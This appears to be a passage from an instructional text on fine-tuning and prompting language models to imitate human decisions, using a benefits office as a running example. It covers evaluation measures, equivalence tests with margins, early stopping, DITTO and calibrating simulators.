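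Training on human choices can even make a model worse at a new task. One of the new experiments was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on this task from 0.28 to 0.63, where lower is better.

Adding more participants of the same kind improved the score less and less. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data for their largest model, the successive gains were 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so these results don't measure the value of adding new kinds of task. New kinds of task would probably help more, given how far apart the models were on unfamiliar experiments.

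If the benefits office only expects more claims of the same types, a small model is probably enough. If it expects a new benefit next year, it should choose a larger one. But its 28 training caseworkers supply only 2,800 decisions, while the smallest subset in Oh and Gobet's study had around 670,000. With so little data, a high rank makes it easier for the model to memorise individual caseworkers, so the office should start with a low one.

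### Telling the model who the person is

A common way to make a language model more human-like is to describe the person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201 by putting a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers when available. The interview made almost no difference to predictions of individual choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. This held even in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where knowing the participant's age should have helped.

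Two-hour interviews did help a model predict people's survey answers in Park and colleagues' study, but an interview contains far more than a list of demographic facts, and survey answers depend more on a person's views than keypresses in a learning task do. The Psych-201 transcripts also include the participant's earlier choices, which may already reveal most of what their age or education could add.

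This suggests that a caseworker's past decisions are more useful to the office for training the imitator than their job title and years of service. Leaving out those details also avoids collecting personal data for little benefit.

### Learning from published averages

Records of individual choices are often private, and many published studies report only averages and other summary figures. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on both kinds of data. They started from a version of Qwen with 35 billion parameters and minimised three losses at once:

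L = L_pred + 8 L_meas + L_pop

- L_pred is the negative log-likelihood of answers that a person really gave. The model reads some of the person's other answers or writing and predicts the ones that the researchers withheld. The training data had about 1.07 million such answers.
- L_meas is the squared error in estimating the person's psychological traits, such as conscientiousness or anxiety. There are 109 of them, each on a scale from −1 to 1.
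- L_pop is the negative log-likelihood of answers from artificial respondents, whom the researchers constructed to match published results.

Ye and colleagues built those respondents from answers that several language models had given to the questions in 63 experiments. They selected and edited the answers, changing as few as possible, until each group had the published sample size and closely matched the published averages, standard deviations and differences between groups. All respondents in a group share the same prompt but have different answers, so Chiron learns the spread of answers in the group, just as an imitator learns to give claim 17 a 70% chance of approval.

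However, an average and a standard deviation don't fully describe how a group's answers are distributed. On a seven-point scale, a group in which half the people answer 2 and half answer 6 has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. So does a group whose answers are spread evenly over all seven points. When the published figures fit both distributions, the shape of the artificial answers comes from the language models that generated them.

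Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with four models that were given only a prompt: its own starting model and the newer GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Share of withheld answers predicted correctly | Chiron | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 subject areas | 50.4% | 38.2–41.8% |
| New people, 25 familiar areas | 52.2% | 38.9–42.5% |
| Four areas new to Chiron's prediction training | 39.1% | 31.2–37.0% |

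Chiron's lead over the best prompted model shrinks from about ten points in familiar areas to two in new ones, so much of its advantage seems to come from having seen how other people answered the same questionnaires.

Chiron's results on groups are more impressive. For 15 experiments kept out of training, the researchers simulated each group of participants and compared the simulated effects with the human ones. Chiron's estimates of Cohen's d were off by 0.22 on average, while its starting model was off by 0.80 and the three newer models by 1.25 to 3.90.

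The newer models did so badly mainly because their simulated people were too alike. Suppose a new form raises caseworkers' confidence by half a point on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, so the effect size is d = 0.5. If a model gets the half-point increase right but its simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the effect size becomes d = 2.5. In one experiment, the three newer models produced no variation within some groups.

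Chiron did worse than the prompted models on one measure, the F1 score for statistical significance (0.678, against 0.741 to 0.785). F1 gives credit for correctly predicting a significant result but not for correctly predicting a non-significant one. Of 53 tests, Chiron correctly called 20 significant and 14 not significant, or 34 in total. The prompted models correctly called 29 to 31 significant but only 2 to 5 not significant, or 31 to 36 in total. Chiron is no better overall at predicting whether a result will be significant, but it misses more real effects and predicts fewer that aren't there.

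### Fine-tuning or prompting

Training an existing model further, as Centaur and Chiron do, is called *fine-tuning*. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put instructions, examples or facts about the person into the prompt.

| Approach | Cost | Human decisions needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a chatbot | No training, but a charge for every answer | None for training, some for testing | Too little variety, exaggerated effects |
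| Prompt a base model | No training, but needs access to the model's probabilities | A few earlier decisions to show the pattern | Sensitive to the format of the prompt |
| Fine-tune a small model | Hours on one chip | Many, from the same kind of task | Poor predictions on unfamiliar tasks |
| Fine-tune a large model | Days on one chip | Many, from varied tasks if it must handle new ones | Overfitting if training runs too long |

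Prompting is the quickest way to get a first version, especially if the office has few decisions. But if the chatbot gives only an answer and not its probability, the office has to run it many times on each claim to see how much its answers vary. Running it 40 times on each of 100 claims takes 4,000 requests.

Rewording the prompt may not fix a chatbot's bias. Shapira and colleagues tried ten versions of their prompt, including one that asked for a prediction of what a human would do and others that described a selfish, emotional or naive player. The base models still beat the chatbots in 959 of 1,003 bargaining and negotiation comparisons. But the base models needed a structured format, because with plain-language prompts they put too little probability on the permitted answers for the researchers to score them.

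Prompting can also require a lot of computing. Oh and Gobet's comparison includes GeCCo, which has a language model write formulas for human choice as computer code and revise them after each test. GeCCo trains no language model, but it takes up to eight hours per type of task on four A100 chips. It produces a formula that a person can read.

Fine-tuning makes most sense when the office has many decisions and expects to use the imitator repeatedly on similar claims. It costs more than prompting at the start, but a small fine-tuned model is cheap to run and gives a probability for each claim directly. It will also copy the quirks of the caseworkers in the training data more than a prompted model would, because a prompted model is given few or none of their decisions.

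With only 2,800 training decisions, the office should try both prompting and fine-tuning. It could prompt a base model with a few caseworkers' transcripts, then fine-tune a model of a few billion parameters for a single pass with low-rank adapters, and compare the two on the validation caseworkers. If neither scores clearly below the baseline of about 0.611, the office should check its records and transcripts before paying for a larger model.

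## Choosing the measure and setting the limit

Once the benefits office has a first imitator, it has to decide, before seeing the results, what will count as a match. Training minimised the negative log-likelihood, but the office may care more about another measure, such as how many claims go to specialists. The choice matters because common measures can rank the same imitators in opposite orders.

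### What each measure compares

*Case-by-case agreement* is the share of cases in which the imitator and the person make the same decision. It suits a delegate that decides claims in caseworker 8's name, because each decision affects a claimant. It doesn't measure how confident the imitator was.

Negative log-likelihood scores the imitator's probabilities, so it suits an imitator whose probabilities somebody will use. The office might send a claim to a second reader whenever the imitator's probability of approval falls between 0.4 and 0.6. But this measure depends only on the probability the imitator gave to the person's answer. If a caseworker estimates that a claim will take 6 days, an imitator that put nearly all its probability on 7 days can score as badly as one that put it on 60.

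A *distance between distributions* compares the spread of a group's answers with the spread of the imitator's, regardless of who gave which answer. It suits simulated populations, such as a panel of artificial consumers. Suppose five caseworkers estimate that a claim will take 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, and the imitator says 6 days all five times. The averages are identical, but two common distances pick up the difference:

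- The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest gap between the two cumulative shares. Two of the five people said less than 6 days and the imitator never did, so the distance is 0.4.
- The *Wasserstein distance* is the average amount by which the imitator's answers would have to move, by the shortest route, to become the people's answers. Here it is (4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 5 = 2.4 days. It equals the area between the two cumulative curves, ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx.

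If all five people had said 6 days, an imitator that always output 7 and one that always output 60 would both have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 1, the maximum. Their Wasserstein distances would be 1 day and 54 days. The Wasserstein distance is therefore usually better for quantities. For options with no natural order, such as approving a claim, referring it or sending it back, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is more suitable than either.

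*Effect reproduction* compares how much people's decisions and the imitator's change between two conditions, for example, how much approvals rise when the office introduces a clearer form. Researchers need this measure if they want to test interventions on simulated people. An imitator can match the effect exactly and still get the approval rates wrong, as when the new form raises people's approvals from 60% to 65% and the imitator's from 80% to 85%.

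### Why no imitator wins on all of them

Seventy percent of caseworkers approve claim 17. An imitator that always approves it agrees with a randomly chosen caseworker 70% of the time, but its decisions have no spread. An imitator that approves it 70% of the time matches the caseworkers' spread but agrees with a randomly chosen caseworker only 58% of the time. An imitator that approves the claim with probability q agrees 0.3 + 0.4q of the time, so agreement is highest when q = 1.

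| Probability of approval, q | Agreement with a random caseworker | Negative log-likelihood | Gap from the human approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 | 20 points |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.611 | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.765 | 20 points |
| 1.0 | 70% | infinite | 30 points |

(With only two options, the last column is also the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and, if we place the options one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance.)

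An office that tunes its imitator for agreement will therefore push it towards unanimity. But the conflict is partly avoidable, because it concerns the decisions and not the probabilities behind them. An imitator that has learned q = 0.7 can give the more likely answer when it stands in for one person, and draw answers at random according to q when it simulates the whole office.

Another popular measure favours unanimity even more clearly. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses a "Turing test" that takes one answer from the model and one from a person. The model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. On claim 17, an imitator that always approves wins whenever the person referred the claim, which is 30% of the time. A second caseworker in the imitator's place would win only 21% of the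 time (0.7 × 0.3), so the test scores the imitator higher than a real caseworker.

### The conflict in real comparisons

The same thing happens with real models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on economic games, personality questionnaires and other tasks. It ranked the models twice, first by how well each model predicted individuals and then by how well each model's pooled predictions matched the population. Centaur came 18th on individuals and 2nd on the population, while GPT-5.6 Sol came 4th and 11th.

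One task was to predict a person's answer to a questionnaire item from their demographics. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 32.4% of the time and Centaur 24.7%, but Centaur's Wasserstein distance from the human answers was about half as large (0.43, against 0.88). Centaur is probably better at imitation than its overall rank of 18th suggests, because the individual ranking also seems to count tasks where the goal is to be correct, such as an economics contest.

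Huang and colleagues also compared averages and spreads for seven of the leading models. The six general-purpose models had 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation, while Centaur had 93%. But some of the general-purpose models were closer than Centaur to the human average. Claude Opus 5's average was off by 0.26 human standard deviations, and Centaur's by 0.38.

A model can still do well on both rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 2nd at predicting individuals and 1st at matching the population. Fine-tuning two models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour also improved both measures, by 46% to 63% for the population match and 4% to 12% for individual predictions.

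Saxena and colleagues found a similar conflict between two kinds of model. They compared eight large language models (LLMs) with ten *decision models*, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. They focused mainly on the four decision models that scored highest on general benchmarks.

In economic games, such as dividing money or choosing how many of 100 boxes to open when one hides a bomb, these four matched the variation in human answers better than the LLMs did. Their Wasserstein distance from the human answers was significantly smaller in 79 of 80 comparisons. But every LLM did better on the Turing test, and several scored higher than people do against each other. The LLMs gave the most common human answers too often.

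There was no such trade-off in a survey that asked how US households would change their spending if their future earnings changed. The four decision models matched the most common answers about as well as the LLMs did, and matched the spread of answers better. Most of the LLMs had a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 1.22 and 2.47, which is worse than the 0.66 they would have scored by giving all seven answers equal probability.

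Giving every answer equal probability was also hard to beat on Wasserstein distance in the games, because people's answers were sometimes spread almost evenly. A small distance may therefore show only that a model's probabilities are spread about as evenly as people's answers. The office should calculate how this equal-probability baseline would score on any measure it uses.

### Matching an effect but not the decisions

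Reproducing an effect is usually easier than reproducing a distribution. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 LLMs on the tasks from nine operations-management experiments in which people had ordered stock, forecast demand or set prices. An LLM counted as reproducing an experiment if it showed the same effects in the same direction with p below 0.01. The largest Qwen model did so for seven of the nine.

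But the distributions from all 11 models differed substantially from the human ones. Zhang and colleagues examined Llama 70B, one of the stronger models, and found that the wrong amount of spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four experiments. In one of them, people ordered widely varying quantities of a high-profit product, while the LLMs kept choosing the same few numbers. Asking Llama to explain its reasoning first mostly changed its average answer and had little effect on the spread. A planner who used these simulations to decide how much spare stock to hold would probably hold too little, because unusually large orders would hardly ever appear.

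People and LLMs can get similar outcomes from different decisions. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), both acted as sellers in 60 rounds of auctions and set the lowest price they would accept. People earned an average of 32.8 per round, and the three LLMs earned between 33.0 and 34.5. However, the standard deviation of people's minimum prices was 23, compared with 8 to 12 for the LLMs. Profit depends mostly on the bids as long as the minimum price isn't too high, so it would be a poor measure of whether an LLM sells as people do.

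The largest study of effects, *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), first repeated 154 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4. A later version covers 156. According to Hullman and colleagues, the LLMs in that version reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

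The second figure makes the first less informative, because an imitator that finds nearly everything significant will reproduce most real effects but can't help a researcher work out which effects are real. The LLMs do seem to get the direction of effects right most of the time. In the 2024 version, GPT-4's effects pointed the same way as people's 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

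Some of the 83% may be real effects that the original experiments were too small to detect. But the effect sizes didn't match well either. Only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and in about half of all cases the whole interval was above it. One likely reason is that GPT-4's responses varied too little, which inflates standardised effects, as it did for the chatbots that Ye and colleagues compared with Chiron.

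High accuracy on individual decisions also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

This happens when the errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. Suppose the imitator approves claims from parents 2 percentage points too often and claims from other people 2 points too rarely. If the groups are the same size, its overall approval rate is correct, but its estimate of the difference between them is off by 4 points. An office that plans to compare parents with other claimants should therefore test that comparison directly.

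### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Whatever the measure, the office will have only a sample of human decisions, so it needs a statistical test. A common mistake is to run an ordinary significance test, get a p-value above 0.05 and declare a match. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one journal. Nearly all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result.

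A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. With few people, the same data might also be unsurprising if the difference were large. Suppose the imitator approves 72% of claims and five caseworkers approve 64% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points between caseworkers. The p-value is about 0.21, so the 8-point difference is not significant, but the true difference could easily be 15 points.

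A builder who relied on this test could get a "match" by asking fewer people. But with thousands of caseworkers, a difference of half a point would be statistically significant, even though it might not matter to anyone.

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test on a sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. An *equivalence test* can show that the difference is probably smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

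### The equivalence test, step by step

Suppose 40 caseworkers whose decisions were not used in training decide the 100 claims. They approve 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between caseworkers. The imitator approves 72%, and the office has run so many simulations that this figure has almost no sampling error. Before the test, the office set a margin of ±5 percentage points.

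1. Calculate the difference: 72 − 70 = 2 points.
2. Calculate its standard error: 12 / √40 = 1.90 points. The 40 is the number of caseworkers, not of decisions, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.
3. Test whether the true difference could be as low as −5. The observed difference is (2 + 5) / 1.90 = 3.69 standard errors above that bound. With 40 people it needs to be at least 1.685 above, so the imitator passes this half.
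4. Test whether the true difference could be as high as +5. The observed difference is (5 − 2) / 1.90 = 1.58 standard errors below that bound. It needs to be at least 1.685 below, so the imitator fails this half.
5. Declare equivalence only if both halves pass. The p-value for the whole test is the larger of the two, here about 0.06.

Lakens calls this procedure *two one-sided tests*. An equivalent shortcut is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end. Here the interval runs from −1.2 to 5.2, so it extends just outside the margin.

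More caseworkers would narrow the interval even if both averages stayed the same:

| Caseworkers | 90% interval for the difference | p-value of the ordinary test | Equivalent within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.2 to 5.2 | 0.30 | No |
| 100 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 400 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 0.001 | Yes |

The ordinary test shows no significant difference with 40 or 100 caseworkers, but of these two samples, only the one with 100 is large enough to show equivalence. With 400, the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter by the office's standard. Failing to show equivalence with 40 caseworkers doesn't mean the imitator is a bad match, because the data are consistent with both no difference and a difference of just over 5 points. Lakens calls this result undetermined.

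Before it starts the test, the office should work out how many caseworkers it needs. If the true difference is zero, about 50 caseworkers give the imitator an 80% chance of passing. If the true difference is 2 points, the same chance requires about 100, and with 40 the chance is slightly below half. The six caseworkers the office set aside for its final test are far too few. With six, the interval would extend almost 10 points on either side of the observed difference, so even a perfect imitator would fail.

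Binz and colleagues used this test on Centaur. In the *horizon task*, a person repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards and has to decide when to explore and when to stay with the one that looks better. The researchers let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the model. Its average reward was 54.12 and people's was 52.78, both with standard deviations of about 2.9. With a margin of ±3 points, the equivalence test gave P = 0.02, so Centaur passed.

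That margin is generous because three points is slightly more than the standard deviation between people. A model whose average equalled the score of a person at about the 85th percentile would be only just outside it. Judging by the p-value, the 90% interval probably ran from about 0 to 2.7 points, so Centaur would have failed with a margin of ±2.

Average reward has the same weakness as profit in the auctions, since different ways of playing can earn the same amount. Binz and colleagues partly dealt with this by also measuring how much Centaur explored the option it knew less about, and found that it explored about as much as people did.

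An equivalence test fails a system for being better than people as well as for being worse. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a study of when LLMs can replace human annotators, simulated a model that was better than the humans. The model passed 98.4% of the time when tested for being at least about as good as the humans, but only 3% of the time when tested for equivalence. An office should use the first kind of test if it wants correct decisions, or an equivalence test, which needs more data, if it wants decisions like its caseworkers'.

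### Where the margin comes from

The result depends heavily on the margin, so the office has to be able to justify the margin it chooses. The best justification is based on the consequences of errors. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year and its specialists could take on 300 more referrals. The imitator's approval rate can then be up to 3 points too low. If extra approvals are more expensive and the office can afford only 100 of them, the rate can be at most 1 point too high.

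The margin doesn't have to be symmetrical, so the office can use −3 to +1. An imitator whose approval rate is 2 points too high would then fail no matter how many caseworkers took part, although it passed at ±5 with 100 caseworkers.

Where costs are hard to state, the smallest difference that people notice may serve as the limit instead. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who start to say they feel "slightly better" when their rating improves by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale.

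The office could also measure how much two groups of people differ from each other. Several research teams had run the same experiments, and Zhang and colleagues used the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of the resulting human datasets as their benchmark. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applies the idea to annotation by measuring how much agreement among annotators changes when an LLM replaces one of them. It sets the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the usual variation between humans.

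This standard is demanding when the human samples are large. In *BehaviorBench*, the best model on each task was on average 4.6 times as far from the human distribution as resampled human answers were.

However, the limit can become too lenient when samples are small. Two random groups of 40 caseworkers from the same workforce would differ by about 2.1 points on average by chance, and two groups of 10 by about 4.3, so an office that collected less data would get a wider limit. Comparing large groups from different offices is safer because their differences are more likely to be real.

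For agreement and negative log-likelihood, the office can use the noise ceiling to set a realistic limit. If the ceiling for claim 17 is 70%, for example, requiring 90% agreement would be pointless. The office could instead require the imitator to close, say, 80% of the gap between a simple baseline and the ceiling. But even an imitator that reaches the ceiling might not be good enough for the job.

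As a last resort, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest difference that the study could reliably rule out. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.41 standard deviations, or 5 points if the standard deviation is 12. This margin at least reflects what the data can show, but not whether 5 points would matter to a claimant.

### When predicting "no effect" is enough to pass

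A margin for an effect should also be checked against the size of the effect, because many effects are small. Suppose a new form raises caseworkers' approvals by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point, and the office's margin is ±5. An imitator unaffected by the form would predict an effect of zero. The 90% interval for its error would reach 2 + 1.645 × 1 = 3.6 points from zero, which is within the margin, so the imitator would pass.

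*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyses GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from US survey experiments, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, but predicting zero for every effect passed on 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 passed.

The other 16 passes are better evidence that GPT-4 predicted something, because a model with no real response to the experiments would have had only about 1.6 such passes by chance.

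A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had the same problem. It answered as the participants in two experiments on social norms, in one of which Americans learned that 79% of their fellow Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The model passed three of the four equivalence tests on what people intended to do, but a prediction of zero effect passed all four. Its answers about what other people think shifted by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for the human participants, so it had barely responded to the information.

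The office can check for this before it runs any simulations. For the new form, a margin above 3.6 points lets a prediction of zero pass, and a margin below 1.6 points (1.645 standard errors) is too narrow for any independent simulation to pass. Only a margin between the two can distinguish an imitator that responds to the form from one that doesn't. If the consequences of an error call for a margin outside that range, the office needs either more human data or a separate test of whether the imitator responds at all. Shao and colleagues calculate that a margin of 0.2 standard deviations requires at least 136 people in each condition, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 540.

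### Writing the criterion down

One measure will rarely be enough, least of all the overall approval rate, which random approvals can match. If the office wants to simulate its workforce, it might write down these requirements before the final test, which would use at least 100 new caseworkers:

- The 90% interval for the difference in approval rates lies between −3 and +3 points.
- The negative log-likelihood is at least 0.05 below that of a model that gives every claim the same probability of approval.
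- The standard deviation of approval rates between simulated caseworkers is between 9 and 15 points, where the human figure is 12.

The imitator has to meet all three.

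## Repeating the comparison and deciding when to stop

The office's first imitator will probably fail at least one of the three requirements, and the office can use the failure to decide what to change. If the imitator's negative log-likelihood is barely below that of a constant guess, it is using little of the information in the claims and may need more training or more decisions to learn from. If its simulated caseworkers are all about equally strict, the office can describe them differently or change the mix.

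| What the builder changes | Example | Ways to search | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Train for another pass | Early stopping, DITTO | Memorising the people in the training data |
| The prompt or the description of the person | Add "strict about missing papers" | LLM-written revisions, adding features one at a time | Text that fits only a few recent decisions |
| The mix of simulated people | Count strict caseworkers twice | Reweighting | Some kinds of people may be missing altogether |
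| The parameters of a simulator | Average strictness and how much it varies | Approximate Bayesian computation, LLM proposals | Very different settings can fit equally well |

The office should check its records first, since no amount of tuning will recover a phone call that nobody logged.

### Training for longer

*Early stopping* uses validation data to decide how long to train:

1. Train the imitator on the 28 training caseworkers for one pass and save it.
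2. Score the saved version on the six validation caseworkers.
3. Repeat until the validation score has gone a set number of passes without improving, say two.
4. Go back to the saved version with the best validation score.

The negative log-likelihoods might look like this:

| Passes | Training caseworkers | Validation caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
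| 4 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The training score keeps improving, but after the third pass the imitator is mostly learning the habits of those 28 people. The office stops after the fifth pass and keeps the third version. Its score of 0.56 makes it look slightly better than it is, because the office picked the lowest of five scores.

Early stopping won't reveal that an imitator has memorised the 100 claims unless the office has held back some claims as well as caseworkers.

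### Ranking a person's examples above the model's own

With only a handful of examples from one person, ordinary training overfits almost at once. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, get more out of each example with a method called DITTO. It belongs to online imitation learning, as do DAgger and adversarial imitation. The model's own outputs serve as examples of what the person would not have written:

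1. Train the model briefly on the person's examples, of which there are fewer than ten.
2. Have the model write several new outputs for each example's prompt.
3. Form pairs of a better and a worse text. In 70% of the pairs, the person's example ranks above an output from the latest version of the model. In 20%, it ranks above an output from an earlier version. In the other 10%, a later version's output ranks above an earlier version's.
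4. Train the model on these pairs, then return to step 2 with the new version.

For each pair, the training loss is

−log σ(α(Δ_better − Δ_worse))

where Δ is how much the log-probability of a text has risen since step 1, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the better text becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

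Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, using seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to something the author had written. DITTO won 72% of its comparisons on emails and blog posts, against 57% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 83% on news articles, against 74%. However, on emails and blog posts it was the best method for only five of the ten authors. In a separate study, 16 people judged emails written to match their own style, and DITTO won 69% of the time, against 56% for fine-tuning.

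The win rate fell from 70% to 57% when all the model's outputs were generated at the start of training instead of fresh in each round. It also changed with the number of rounds. It dipped slightly in the second round but was 31.5% higher in the fourth than in the first, so a rule that stopped at the first drop would have ended the run too early. After more than six rounds it got worse, probably because of overfitting.

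These tests were about writing style, where it is reasonable to assume that the person's own text is better than the model's. Decisions are different because the same person might decide the same case differently on another day. Suppose caseworker 8 would approve a claim 70% of the time and happened to approve it on the day of the study. DITTO would lower the probability of referral whenever the model produced one, and no recorded referral would raise it again. An office that needs realistic probabilities should therefore check the negative log-likelihood after every round.

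### Changing the mix of people or the settings of a simulator

Sometimes the individual simulated people are plausible but their proportions are wrong. Suppose 30% of real caseworkers are strict, meaning they approve fewer than 60% of claims, but only 15% of simulated caseworkers are. The office can give each strict simulated caseworker a weight of 2 (30/15) and each of the others a weight of 0.82 (70/85). Reweighting doesn't require running the model again, but it can't help if the simulation contains no strict caseworkers.

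In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reweighted simulated players whose descriptions came from three general-purpose libraries. They chose the weights using one set of games, kept them between a quarter and four, and applied them to new games. The error fell by 25% to 35% in one type of game and hardly changed in another. In a third, it seemed to fall by 4% to 13%, though the data were also consistent with no improvement.

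When the imitator is a simulator with a few numerical parameters, the builder can use *approximate Bayesian computation*. This method keeps every parameter setting whose simulated results fall within a tolerance of the observed ones. Suppose the office's simulator gives each caseworker a personal approval rate, drawn from a distribution with average m and standard deviation s:

1. Draw m at random between 50% and 90%, and s between 0 and 20 percentage points.
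2. Simulate 40 caseworkers who each decide 100 claims.
3. Keep m and s if the simulated approval rate is within 2 points of the real 70% and the standard deviation between simulated caseworkers is within 2 points of the real 12.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

About 200 settings would be kept. Their values of s would centre on about 11 rather than 12, because chance adds some spread when each person decides only 100 claims (√(11.1² + 4.6²) ≈ 12). Halving both tolerances would leave about 50 settings, so keeping as many under a stricter match requires many more simulations. The office also has to choose the right results to compare, because almost any value of s could be kept if it compared only the approval rate.

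The result is a range of settings that fit the data, whereas most search methods return a single best one. A single setting can fit closely and still make no sense. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model of anal cancer with ten unknown parameters, one per age group, each giving the yearly chance that a precancerous lesion would regress. Without restrictions on these parameters, the simulated cancer rates matched the real ones almost perfectly, but the fitted chances jumped up and down from one age group to the next. Requiring that the chance never rise with age removed the jumps and still allowed a very close fit.

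### Letting a language model write the revisions

Gómez-Guillén and colleagues use an LLM to search for simulator parameters. The LLM reads a description of the simulator, the parameters tried so far and the error in each age group, then proposes new parameters and gives a reason. Ordinary code runs the simulation. The loop ends after 16 simulations and returns the best parameters found.

The LLM's median error was about 27 times lower than that of a modern search algorithm that used 110 simulations when the parameters were unrestricted, but the two were about equally accurate when they were restricted. The LLM took four to seven times as long overall, so the method makes most sense when each simulation is slow. If no fit is acceptable, the builder can read the log to see whether the LLM misread the errors or kept switching between two regions. However, the test used a disease model whose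 parameters had well-known meanings, and an LLM may have less information to guide it when fitting human decisions.

An LLM can also revise the description of a person. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, did this for 15 people who chose between an expressway and a local road in 160 rounds. One LLM imitated each traveller, using a memory of past trips and a written persona. After each training round, another LLM revised the persona:

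1. Use the current persona to predict the person's last eight choices.
2. For each wrong prediction, write down what in the persona may have caused it.
3. Combine these criticisms into several candidate personas.
4. Predict the eight choices again with each candidate, and keep the old persona unless the best candidate makes fewer errors.
5. Merge the winning candidate with a description based on up to 80 rounds, so that the persona doesn't depend too heavily on the last eight.

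The acceptance rule in step 4 is sensible, but the procedure adopts the merged persona without testing it, so the text in use differs from the text that passed.

Liu and colleagues trained on the first 80 rounds and tested on the last 80. The revised personas predicted 65.5% of choices, against 54.9% for an LLM with only a memory of past trips. But based on the published route shares, always predicting the road each person had preferred in the first half would have been right about 62% of the time, so the personas may have added only about three percentage points. The test also used later choices by the same 15 people, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for anyone else.

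*CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) revises descriptions for a whole population. It simulates 3,000 residents of Tokyo with LLMs and tries to match population statistics such as how people travel. An LLM compares the simulated statistics with the real ones and proposes a change for one group, for example that older residents should prefer to stay closer to home. Another LLM then rewrites the instructions for each resident in the group. It may add only tendencies, and the system rejects words such as "always" and "never". A tree search chooses which changes to build on and can return to an earlier version if a later change doesn't help.

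The search minimizes a score that includes two penalties. One applies if urgent needs for food or sleep interrupt residents' activities too often. The other applies if the variety of decisions within groups falls below 80% of its starting level. Without such penalties, a search could match the averages by making everyone alike. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best score improves by no more than 0.005 over five rounds.

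The rest of the score is a geometric mean of the errors, each divided by its starting value, so the score can improve even when one error gets worse. If one of two errors falls to a hundredth of its starting value and the other doubles, the score still drops from 1 to 0.14. An office with several requirements should check each one separately.

CityReal's tuned residents matched a national time-use survey far better than untuned ones, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.0016 instead of 0.066. But the search had apparently tuned them to these same statistics, so the result mainly shows that the search worked. A harder test was to predict which of five well-being categories real survey respondents fell into. CityReal achieved a macro F1 of 0.43 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.38 for the best earlier LLM simulation and 0.45 for a conventional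 model trained on real activity data.

### Adding one feature at a time

Na and colleagues also looked for better descriptions, but they tested each piece of information separately and kept new people and new rules for the end. They used three kinds of game:

- In *public-goods games*, people repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared account that benefits the group.
- In *bargaining games*, three people trade chips whose values differ from player to player and are private.
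- In *money-request games*, two players each ask for an amount and receive it, plus a bonus that depends on both requests. In the classic version, the bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly one less than the other.

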